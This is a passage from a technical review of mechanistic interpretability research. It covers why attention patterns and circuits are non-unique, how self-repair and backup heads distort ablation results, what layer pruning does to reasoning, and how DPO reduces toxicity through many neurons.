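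An inspector who saw only the flat attention pattern could not distinguish this model from one that had learned nothing, because the information about brackets is in the value matrix $W_V$ and the feed-forward block.

### Two different models with the same matrix

Inspecting a weight matrix instead has the same problem. Wen and colleagues start with a large transformer whose weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, then prune it by setting some weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. To imitate a target transformer with $L$ layers, they use a random one that is wider and has $4L$ layers. With high probability, some way of pruning it makes it match the target to within any chosen error. This works because, among enough random numbers, some subset adds up to almost any value required.

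The imitation needs only half of the layers. The researchers prune the other $2L$, which can be at any depth, so that they pass their input on almost unchanged. Given any matrix in the random network and two target transformers that do different things, the researchers can make the matrix's layer one of these idle layers in both imitations and prune the matrix identically. The two resulting networks then behave differently but share that matrix.

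The proof assumes bounded inputs and target matrices that never lengthen a vector, and it adds an adjustable bypass around each normalisation step. A more important limitation is that the shared matrix does not affect the output of either network, so an inspector who first checked which layers do would choose a different matrix. The theorem therefore shows that inspecting a single matrix cannot guarantee a correct verdict, but a well-chosen matrix in a trained model may still be informative.

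### What training produces

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours stack-like solutions even though others exist. They trained models with two layers and one head per layer on balanced strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting a closing bracket from the brackets before it. Most of the models' second-layer attention patterns did not resemble a stack, and the patterns varied with the random starting weights.

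The researchers measured the disagreement between two patterns $A$ and $B$ by adding up the squared differences between their entries:

$$\text{variation}(A, B) = \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2$$

They averaged this over models trained from 40 random initialisations, all tested on the string "]](((())))".

| Patterns compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position information | 2.20 |
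| Ordinary first layer, without position information | 2.27 |
| Restricted first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns | 2.85 |

The trained patterns aren't necessarily random, even though the first two figures are close to the random one. Random patterns tend to spread their weight widely, which keeps them fairly close to each other. Two heads that put all their weight on different single positions in a given row differ by 2 in that row alone, so the total for this string could exceed 30. On unfinished strings, models without position information averaged 14.51, because some concentrated on the current position and others on the start. The measure still shows that equally competent models can have very different patterns.

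The figure of 0.24 shows only that the restricted models agreed with one another, not that they learned a stack. Their patterns changed with how the first layer encoded type and depth, and most of these patterns were not stack-like either.

A clear attention pattern can also mislead. The researchers trained a four-layer model that copied its input with more than 96% accuracy. In some layers, the heads put their weight on closing brackets or on one particular type of bracket. Copying requires no parsing, and the residual stream can carry each token to the output without attention, but an inspector who saw these patterns might have concluded that the layers were parsing the string.

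### The test on longer strings

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length. It would have been correct to conclude that they had not learned the general rule, but unsound to infer it from the absence of a visible stack, because a model with uniform attention also shows no stack and can handle strings of any length.

The balance condition was more informative. Wen and colleagues measured how much of each matched pair's contribution failed to cancel, relative to the rest of the signal. Among models with a restricted first layer, those with larger violations tended to be less accurate on long strings. This measure can't be computed from any single part of the model, because it requires the first layer's outputs and the second layer's key, query and value matrices.

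During training, they then put up to four nested pairs in front of a string and penalised the model if its predictions for the original string changed. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence that better balance caused the improvement, because the penalty directly trains the model to disregard completed pairs. When they repeated the work with unfinished strings, the violations no longer predicted accuracy, although the penalty still helped.

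### How far the results reach

The balance condition is necessary only for models with the restricted first layer. Wen and colleagues argue that larger models can only have more solutions, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. This argument supports their warning about attention patterns, but it doesn't show that larger models must meet the balance condition.

Their theorem for strings of limited length $N$ allows an imbalance at most proportional to $1/N$, but it applies only to models with extremely low error. With two bracket types, equal chances of opening and closing, and 40 tokens, the model's average squared error must be below about $10^{-48}$. Ordinary training doesn't come close to this, so the evidence about real models comes from the experiments.

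The theory also assumes a model that normalises the head's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas a standard GPT model adds first. Attention is an average, so in a standard model the effect of a few unmatched brackets shrinks as the string grows. Matched pairs must still cancel, but cancelling no longer guarantees success at every length.

Bracket languages are also far simpler than English, so a method that fails on brackets can't be assumed to work on English. The bracket result is less informative about how often the method fails in language models, which have many attention heads, including some in which researchers have found readable patterns.

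Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict work that traces how multiple components of a model act together. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), for example, translates a whole one-layer transformer, trained on one type of bracket nested at most two deep, into a short program that reproduces the model's predictions.

The lack of a stack pattern in the attention also doesn't show what the hidden states contain. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe could find the depth in models trained on related languages. Removing the probe's direction reduced their accuracy on whole sequences to nearly zero. These models evidently used the depth, but depth is a single number, while a full stack also records the type of each open bracket.

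### Whether a larger explanation is unique

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on some task. Finding one may not avoid the problem with inspecting single components, because many circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so the count for this small network may exaggerate the problem in larger ones.

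The problem does appear in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They searched for one circuit, then for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Both circuits always gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

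Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and they don't regard circuit discovery as invalid. But if, as in the pruning theorem, choosing which weights to keep can turn a random network into almost any transformer, then a search over GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections might partly construct a mechanism that the full model doesn't normally use.

Their evidence against a common core is also mixed. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. The researchers then reduced the set to three, which still gave 86.7%. When they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found accurate circuits for each order that used none of those three connections.

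Different circuits may also be different samples of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure detected a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules. An inspector who compared only the circuit diagrams would have concluded that the Pythia models used specialised mechanisms, but the functional tests found no reliable evidence of this.

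The level of detail also affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks are similar across examples of the same task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small language models. One question required a model to go from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba". Across all the questions, the copied activations changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups of neurons with no member in common could each change the answer alone.

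The search found such alternatives in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so other neurons might provide alternatives in the cases where it found none.

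## Removing heads and layers to see whether they matter

Researchers often check a circuit by ablating its components. A component may still matter even if the model's score hardly changes without it, because another component may have taken over its work or the test may not have required that work. Researchers saw other components take over when they removed attention heads from GPT-2. The problem of tests that demand too little became clear later, when researchers began to remove whole layers.

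### Backup heads in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues compared circuits using the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which comes from an earlier study of GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model arrives at "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

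The model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. At the final word, "to", other heads use this signal to make the "name movers" attend less to "John". The name movers, three heads in the tenth and eleventh of the model's 12 layers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

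The name movers looked essential. They added more than any other heads to the gap between the two names' scores. They also copied names reliably. In more than 95% of samples, a name fed through one of them came out among the five highest-scoring tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name occurred twice. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%.

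With the name movers removed, the researchers found that other heads now wrote the name. They selected the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, one had favoured the wrong name, and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses. An inspector who relied on ablation would have concluded that the name movers were unimportant, because the backups took over their job. Watching only the intact model would have given little reason to expect this of all eight.

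Removing the feed-forward blocks one at a time was equally misleading, because it made each of the eleven blocks after the first look unnecessary. The model still did the task well when any one of them was removed, but it could not do the task when all eleven were removed together.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether their circuit was missing any parts. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads revealed little difference. But a targeted search found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 units of score, compared with a gap of only 3.56 between the names in the intact model. The circuit was evidently still incomplete, even with its backups.

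### What a small drop can hide

Suppose a head adds 3 units to the score of "Mary". When a researcher removes it, a backup head that normally adds nothing adds 2.5. The researcher measures a drop of 0.5, a sixth of what the removed head was contributing.

The 3 units are the head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's score with everything else held fixed. The drop of 0.5 is its total effect, which includes the response of later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

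$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.5 - (-3) = 2.5$$

The same numbers can arise without any backup. Suppose a later component normally subtracts 2.5 units in response to the head's output, an effect researchers call erasure. Without the head, the component has nothing to erase, so it stops subtracting.

| | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Head's contribution in the intact model | 3 | 3 |
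| Later component's contribution in the intact model | 0 | −2.5 |
| Later component's contribution without the head | 2.5 | 0 |
| Drop in score when the head is gone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in score when both are gone | 3 | 0.5 |

The formula gives a self-repair of 2.5 in both cases, but the head's contribution differs. The head contributes 3 units to the intact model's score if the later component is a backup. If the later component instead erases most of the head's output in the intact model, 0.5 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. Researchers can distinguish the cases by checking what the later component does in the intact model, or by removing both components together. Both checks require knowing which later component to look at.

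### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout can't be the whole explanation, because they found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout.

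In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath and colleagues ran a language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with activations from other prompts and measured how each later layer's direct effect on the answer changed. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

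The late feed-forward blocks, which usually lowered the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, this smaller reduction and stronger attention together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that contributed 3 units would lower the score by only 0.9.

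The balance between the two responses changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from reduced erasure. Someone who read the 70% as evidence of backup components throughout the network would therefore overestimate how much of that 70% was backup.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to withstand the removal of its more important components. If so, ranking components by the damage their removal causes would place some of the most important ones too low. Ranking them by direct effect alone would place early layers too low. These layers contributed almost nothing directly to the answer's score, but removing them did a lot of damage because later layers depended on their output.

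### Why no correction factor will do

Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varies from token to token, so a researcher cannot correct for it by scaling the measured drop by a fixed factor. They removed single heads from models of up to 7 billion parameters while the models processed ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. On average, later components partly repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers. On individual tokens, the repair ranged from very little to more than the head had contributed, in which case removing a helpful head raised the right answer's score. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but its contribution to a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing it.

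Part of the repair doesn't involve another component doing anything differently. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final hidden state by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head tends to make that state smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left. If $S$ is the size before the ablation and $S'$ the size after it, then

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

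Suppose the right answer's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

The size of this distortion depends on what the researcher puts in place of the head's output. Setting the output to zero changes the scale most. Zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right answer's score even when the head had been helping. No attention head or feed-forward block came after it to compensate. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against replacing outputs with zero, and suggest holding the scale fixed during the ablation.

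Erasure is also hard to attribute to particular neurons. A few neurons often did much of the repair on a given prompt, but they differed between prompts. Among the tokens where one head's loss was best repaired, no neuron in the final layer was one of the ten most active repairers on more than 16% of them. Finding the neuron that erases a head's output in one sentence is therefore weak evidence of which neuron will do so in another.

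Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find circuits despite self-repair, because they only have to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if ablation understates their importance. This is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is usually incomplete, but less reassuring for narrow tasks such as the Mary and John sentences, where the backup heads hid almost the entire effect of the name movers.

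### Neighbouring layers in newer models

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later extended the evidence to newer model families. It compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector that the next layer adds. In five of seven families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. That is a large value for vectors with thousands of dimensions, since two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach even −0.1. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

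Patrawala and colleagues rescaled a layer's output to test whether the next layer responds to it. When they doubled the output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction the missing output would have taken, especially early in the network. This looks like self-repair, but they warn that it may be a separate mechanism, and that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. GPT-2 offers some evidence that the mechanisms are separate, because it has backup heads but showed no sign of the correction between neighbouring layers.

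The correction is selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled some directions of the previous layer's output almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, some of what a layer writes never reaches the output, and removing it would have no effect. But they measured vector directions, not the effect on answers, so their results don't show how much ablation understates a layer's importance. Most of the detailed results also come from a model about the size of McGrath's, so the largest current models remain untested.

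### The case for cutting deep layers

Engineers remove layers to make a model run faster and take up less memory. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) and several other papers from around that time found that models could lose many of their deep layers with little effect on their multiple-choice test scores. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, writing that models kept more than 80% of their original accuracy after losing 20–25% of their layers.

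The percentage of its original accuracy that a model keeps makes the loss look smaller than it is. If a model scores 70% on a test with four options per question and keeps 80% of that, its new score is 56%. Random guessing would score 25%, which is about 36% of the original accuracy.

A common way to choose which layers to cut is to measure how much each one changes the hidden state. For a layer that turns $h_\ell$ into $h_{\ell+1}$, the score is, leaving out some details,

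$$\text{block influence} = 1 - \cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})$$

averaged over many tokens. Engineers remove the layers with the lowest scores. The measure is cheap to compute, but it records only how far a layer turns the vector. A small turn can still supply information that the answer depends on.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for why the late layers seem expendable. They used the logit lens to find the layer at which the correct option overtakes the others. This crossover happened at around layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and around layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3 4B. They then removed layers one at a time. Accuracy held up while they cut layers after the crossover and collapsed once they began cutting earlier ones. Models with a later crossover could lose fewer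 layers before accuracy collapsed (correlation −0.96).

The logit lens may put the crossover too late, since it can miss an answer that a layer encodes in another form. The crossover still predicted how much pruning a model could tolerate, which suggests that on multiple-choice questions the last layers mostly increase the model's confidence in an answer it has already selected.

The same paper shows that checking a pruned model by comparing average hidden states can miss severe damage. After the researchers removed half the layers, accuracy collapsed, but the hidden states, averaged over the text, still closely resembled those of the original model. On one test, the average for the last layer of the pruned Llama 3 8B was most similar to layer 24 of the intact model. At the token where the model had to choose an option, however, the last layer was most similar to layer 9.

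### One exam, three ways of scoring it

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested whether a layer's importance depends on how the answers are scored. They removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, gave both models MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and scored it in three ways.

| Scoring method | What counts as correct | Where removing layers did damage |
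|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the options | The right option has the highest probability | Mostly the earliest layers |
| Likelihood of the continuation | The right answer is the most probable continuation | Mostly the earliest layers |
| Free generation | The model writes out a response that ends in the right answer | Middle and deep layers as well |

The exam was the same each time, so the difference must come from the scoring. An inspector using either likelihood method would have judged most of the network expendable, but free generation would have revealed essential layers throughout it.

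How much a layer matters also depends on the task. On a test where LLaMA-3.1-8B had to look up the value stored under a key, removing one of the first few layers lowered its score by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later one lowered it by almost nothing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps, removing any one of certain layers, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by more than 50 points. Within layer 35, the model's last, removing certain single heads lowered the score by about 60 points, although removing most of the others caused little or no loss.

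A fall in generated accuracy doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge or the ability to reason. The model might know the answer but put it in the wrong format, or never stop writing. Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose that removing a layer gives a model a 0.1% chance of going irreversibly wrong at each token. On a question that it answers with one token, nobody would notice. Over a solution of 2,000 tokens, its chance of staying on track is

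$$0.999^{2000} \approx 13.5\%$$

Free generation is therefore the better test of whether a pruned model will work in practice, but it is a poor way to find out exactly what the missing layer did.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so damage to the model has many chances to cause an error. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen3-8B got worse only gradually on MMLU as it lost layers, but its accuracy on difficult mathematics and science problems fell sharply after it lost two or three. At that point, letting it write more tokens didn't help much either. The smaller s1.1-7B was badly impaired after losing just one layer.

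The paper is inconsistent about how removing a single layer affects Qwen3-8B. In the introduction, the model's performance collapses on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but in the detailed results the model still benefits from longer reasoning. In a later experiment, the model with one layer removed solved an average of about 48% of the AIME24 problems across three pruning methods when it could write up to 8,192 tokens, which is too high to call a collapse. The evidence that removing two or three layers causes serious damage is much more consistent.

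The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. In one case, s1.1-7B wrote over and over that 17 divides 83521 − 17. With one pruning method, removing a single layer raised the share of its responses with this kind of repetition from 30% to 83%. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the repetition, but even after fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions, Qwen3-8B with two or three layers removed still performed far below the original. Changing the settings that control how a model picks its words didn't help either, and strong penalties for repetition reduced accuracy.

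When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 from Mistral 7B, the model became much more repetitive but did no worse on their tasks. It gave a valid response first and then rambled.

### How much retraining restores

A layer that a model uses may still be replaceable if the remaining layers can be trained to compensate for its removal. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by removing about a quarter of the layers from several models, then training each pruned model on the original model's answers to a large set of prompts. The pruned Llama 3.1 8B recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write out mathematics, code or summaries.

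The researchers next gave the pruned models a more favourable test by retraining all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K training problems and then testing the models on other problems from the same set.

| Model | Original | After pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

These are the highest scores the models reached at any point during retraining, so they may slightly overstate the pruned versions' performance. Mistral 7B recovered to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally, but the solutions it trained on contained many more mistakes.

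Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the models had lost more than the ability to write long answers. They gave them sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Qwen's accuracy fell from 96% to 37% after pruning and recovered to 74% with retraining. Errors that build up over a long answer can't explain this result, because the answer was a single digit. In a similar test, they asked the model to supply a missing closing bracket in a line of code. Pruning roughly halved its accuracy, and retraining restored only 9.5 percentage points.

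Pruning made both the models' reasoning and their arithmetic worse. The researchers had another language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen and 100 from a pruned and retrained version. Faulty reasoning accounted for 67 of the original's wrong answers and 66 of the pruned model's, while pure arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. But the pruned model got roughly 70% of all problems wrong, compared with about 11% for the original. Faulty reasoning therefore caused wrong answers on about 47% of all problems after pruning, up from about 7%, while pure arithmetic errors rose from about 1.5% to 16%.

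More retraining might close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues worked mainly within the limits of a single GPU, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible. When they used about ten times as much data and computing power on Qwen, it kept 54% of its original GSM8K score instead of 33%, but its average over four generative tasks barely changed because it got worse at some of the others. They also tested a public version of Llama that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. After further fine-tuning, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, although its developers had reported stronger results from a version with several more stages of training.

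Even if retraining fully restored performance, that would show only that a shallower network can learn the same task, not that the original model did not use the missing layers. That may be enough for an engineer who wants a smaller model, but an auditor who wants to know how the existing model works has to study it before retraining.

### Where the redundancy is real

The compression researchers also have evidence beyond multiple-choice scores. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer changes what all the later layers compute. Nearly all the layers seemed to matter for predicting the next token, but those in the second half of the network depended very little on one another, as if each were adjusting the prediction separately. The paper also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and those of an independently trained deeper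 model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers instead of adding new steps.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, across different kinds of training and levels of task difficulty. According to its limitations section, its measures, some of which rely on the logit lens, are simple and somewhat unstable.

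These findings are compatible with the failures on long reasoning. A layer can make a small, independent improvement to each token that barely affects multiple-choice scores but that a long solution needs thousands of times. Whether such a layer is redundant depends on what the model is for. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing two layers made models 10–15% faster and left them with about 85–90% of their original performance. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 30% faster and reduced their memory use by 20–25%. That trade-off could be good for a model that sorts documents into categories and bad for one that writes code.

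Removing layers one at a time can't reliably predict which tasks will survive a larger cut. In the same study, removing almost any single layer did little harm to the summarising of news articles. But after Llama 3.1 8B lost a quarter of its layers and was retrained, it kept 86% of its summarisation performance with one choice of layers and training data, and only 3% with another.

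## Toxic neurons and how language models were made less toxic

Language models learn to insult people and use obscenities from the text they train on, so developers train them further to stop. Research from 2024 found neurons that promote toxic words and showed that they became less active after this further training. This seemed to support the idea that a few neurons were responsible for the abuse, and that an inspector could watch them to check whether the training had worked. Later measurements, however, attributed most of the improvement to other parts of the network.

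### Training on preferred and rejected answers

The researchers made their models less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that, according to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), developers have widely adopted for production models. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Training minimises the average of

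$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one.

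### Finding neurons that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. They made 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's normal output, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 with its activations pushed towards toxicity.

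To find the neurons involved, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's hidden states, averaged over all positions. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and its weights define a toxicity direction in the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, called its value vector, to the stream, and the researchers selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with this direction. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding shows which tokens it promotes. One neuron in layer 19 of GPT-2 promoted swear words and "garbage", and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

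After DPO the models wrote far less abuse, but their weights had hardly changed. The weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout, including those of the toxic neurons. However, training did change how strongly the toxic neurons activated.

In GPT-2, tiny weight changes in earlier layers combined to shift the residual stream consistently away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. If the shift lowers a neuron's input from 0.5 to −0.2, for example, its activation drops from about 0.35 to −0.08. Most of the shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive, which in GPT-2 have small negative activations. If a thousand neurons have activations of −0.1 and training moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 in one direction, the stream shifts by 0.1 in the opposite direction. Llama 2 didn't show this pattern. Its neurons also have a gate that can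 block their output, and after DPO the toxic neurons' gates were largely closed.

Two experiments on GPT-2 supported the idea that these neurons mattered. Lee and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of one toxic neuron's value vector from the final hidden state, which lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. DPO had lowered it to 0.208. They then multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model by ten, which brought the score back up to 0.458.

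Neither experiment measures how much of DPO's effect came from dampening the toxic neurons. In the first, the researchers chose how much of the vector to subtract. In the second, a tenfold increase can make a neuron more active than it ever was before DPO. The results show that toxic neurons can raise or lower toxicity, but DPO may have lowered it mainly in other ways.

### Patching the named neurons

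In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured the toxic neurons' share directly in four models. They trained a toxicity probe for each model and selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it, twice as many as Lee and colleagues had used. They also made a stricter selection, keeping a neuron only if GPT-4o judged at least one of the ten tokens it promoted most to be toxic.

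They then ran DPO and recorded each neuron's average activation over the same 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. Finally, they patched the selected neurons in the original model with these post-DPO averages, left everything else alone and scored the output with an automatic toxicity classifier. The neurons' share is the drop in toxicity from the patch divided by the drop from DPO. For GPT-2 this is

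$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} \approx 23.9\%$$

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Share from neurons that promote toxic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |
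| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |

The paper describes the toxic neurons as fewer than 0.05% of all MLP neurons. That is true of the stricter selections in the three larger models, but the 256 neurons make up about 0.06% of the total in Llama and Mistral, 0.11% in Gemma and 0.26% in GPT-2.

Earlier versions of this research gave different figures because they measured different things. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reported 31.8% after ablating the most toxic neurons. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024) reported 4.9%, based on how far the neurons' output moved along the probe's direction rather than on the toxicity of the text.

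The 2025 figures also depend on the patching method. A neuron that activates strongly only right before a swear word has a low average activation, so patching in an average doesn't reproduce what DPO did to it at that moment. Later components may also partly compensate for the patch, as GPT-2's backup heads did for its name mover heads.

The search may also have missed some toxic neurons. It compares value vectors from every layer with a probe trained on the last layer, and its token filter is in effect a logit lens. Both can overlook a neuron in an earlier layer if that layer encodes toxicity along a different direction. The low shares for Llama and Gemma therefore apply only to the toxic neurons that this method can identify.

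### Where the rest of the reduction came from

Yang and colleagues next calculated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the toxicity direction before and after DPO. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less and the rest contributed more, so the overall improvement was the difference between two large, opposing changes.

They sorted the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the average activation before DPO was positive or negative. The table gives an invented example of each group, in which one unit of activation writes 0.2 units towards or away from toxicity.

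| Value vector points | Activation before and after DPO | Amount written towards toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.200 → 0.180 |
| away from toxicity | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.020 → 0.016 |
| towards toxicity | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.020 → −0.024 |
| away from toxicity | 1.0 → 1.1 | −0.200 → −0.220 |

According to Yang and colleagues, the 2024 account covered only the kind of neuron in the first row. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the four groups had about 60,000 neurons. In GPT-2, 87% of neurons have negative average activations, and the two groups with negative activations contained 90% of the neurons that wrote less toxicity.

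To test whether these changes explained the improvement, the researchers patched the groups into the original models one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place. The resulting toxicity scores give these shares of DPO's reduction:

| Groups patched so far | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
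| Plus away from toxicity, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus towards toxicity, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus away from toxicity, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

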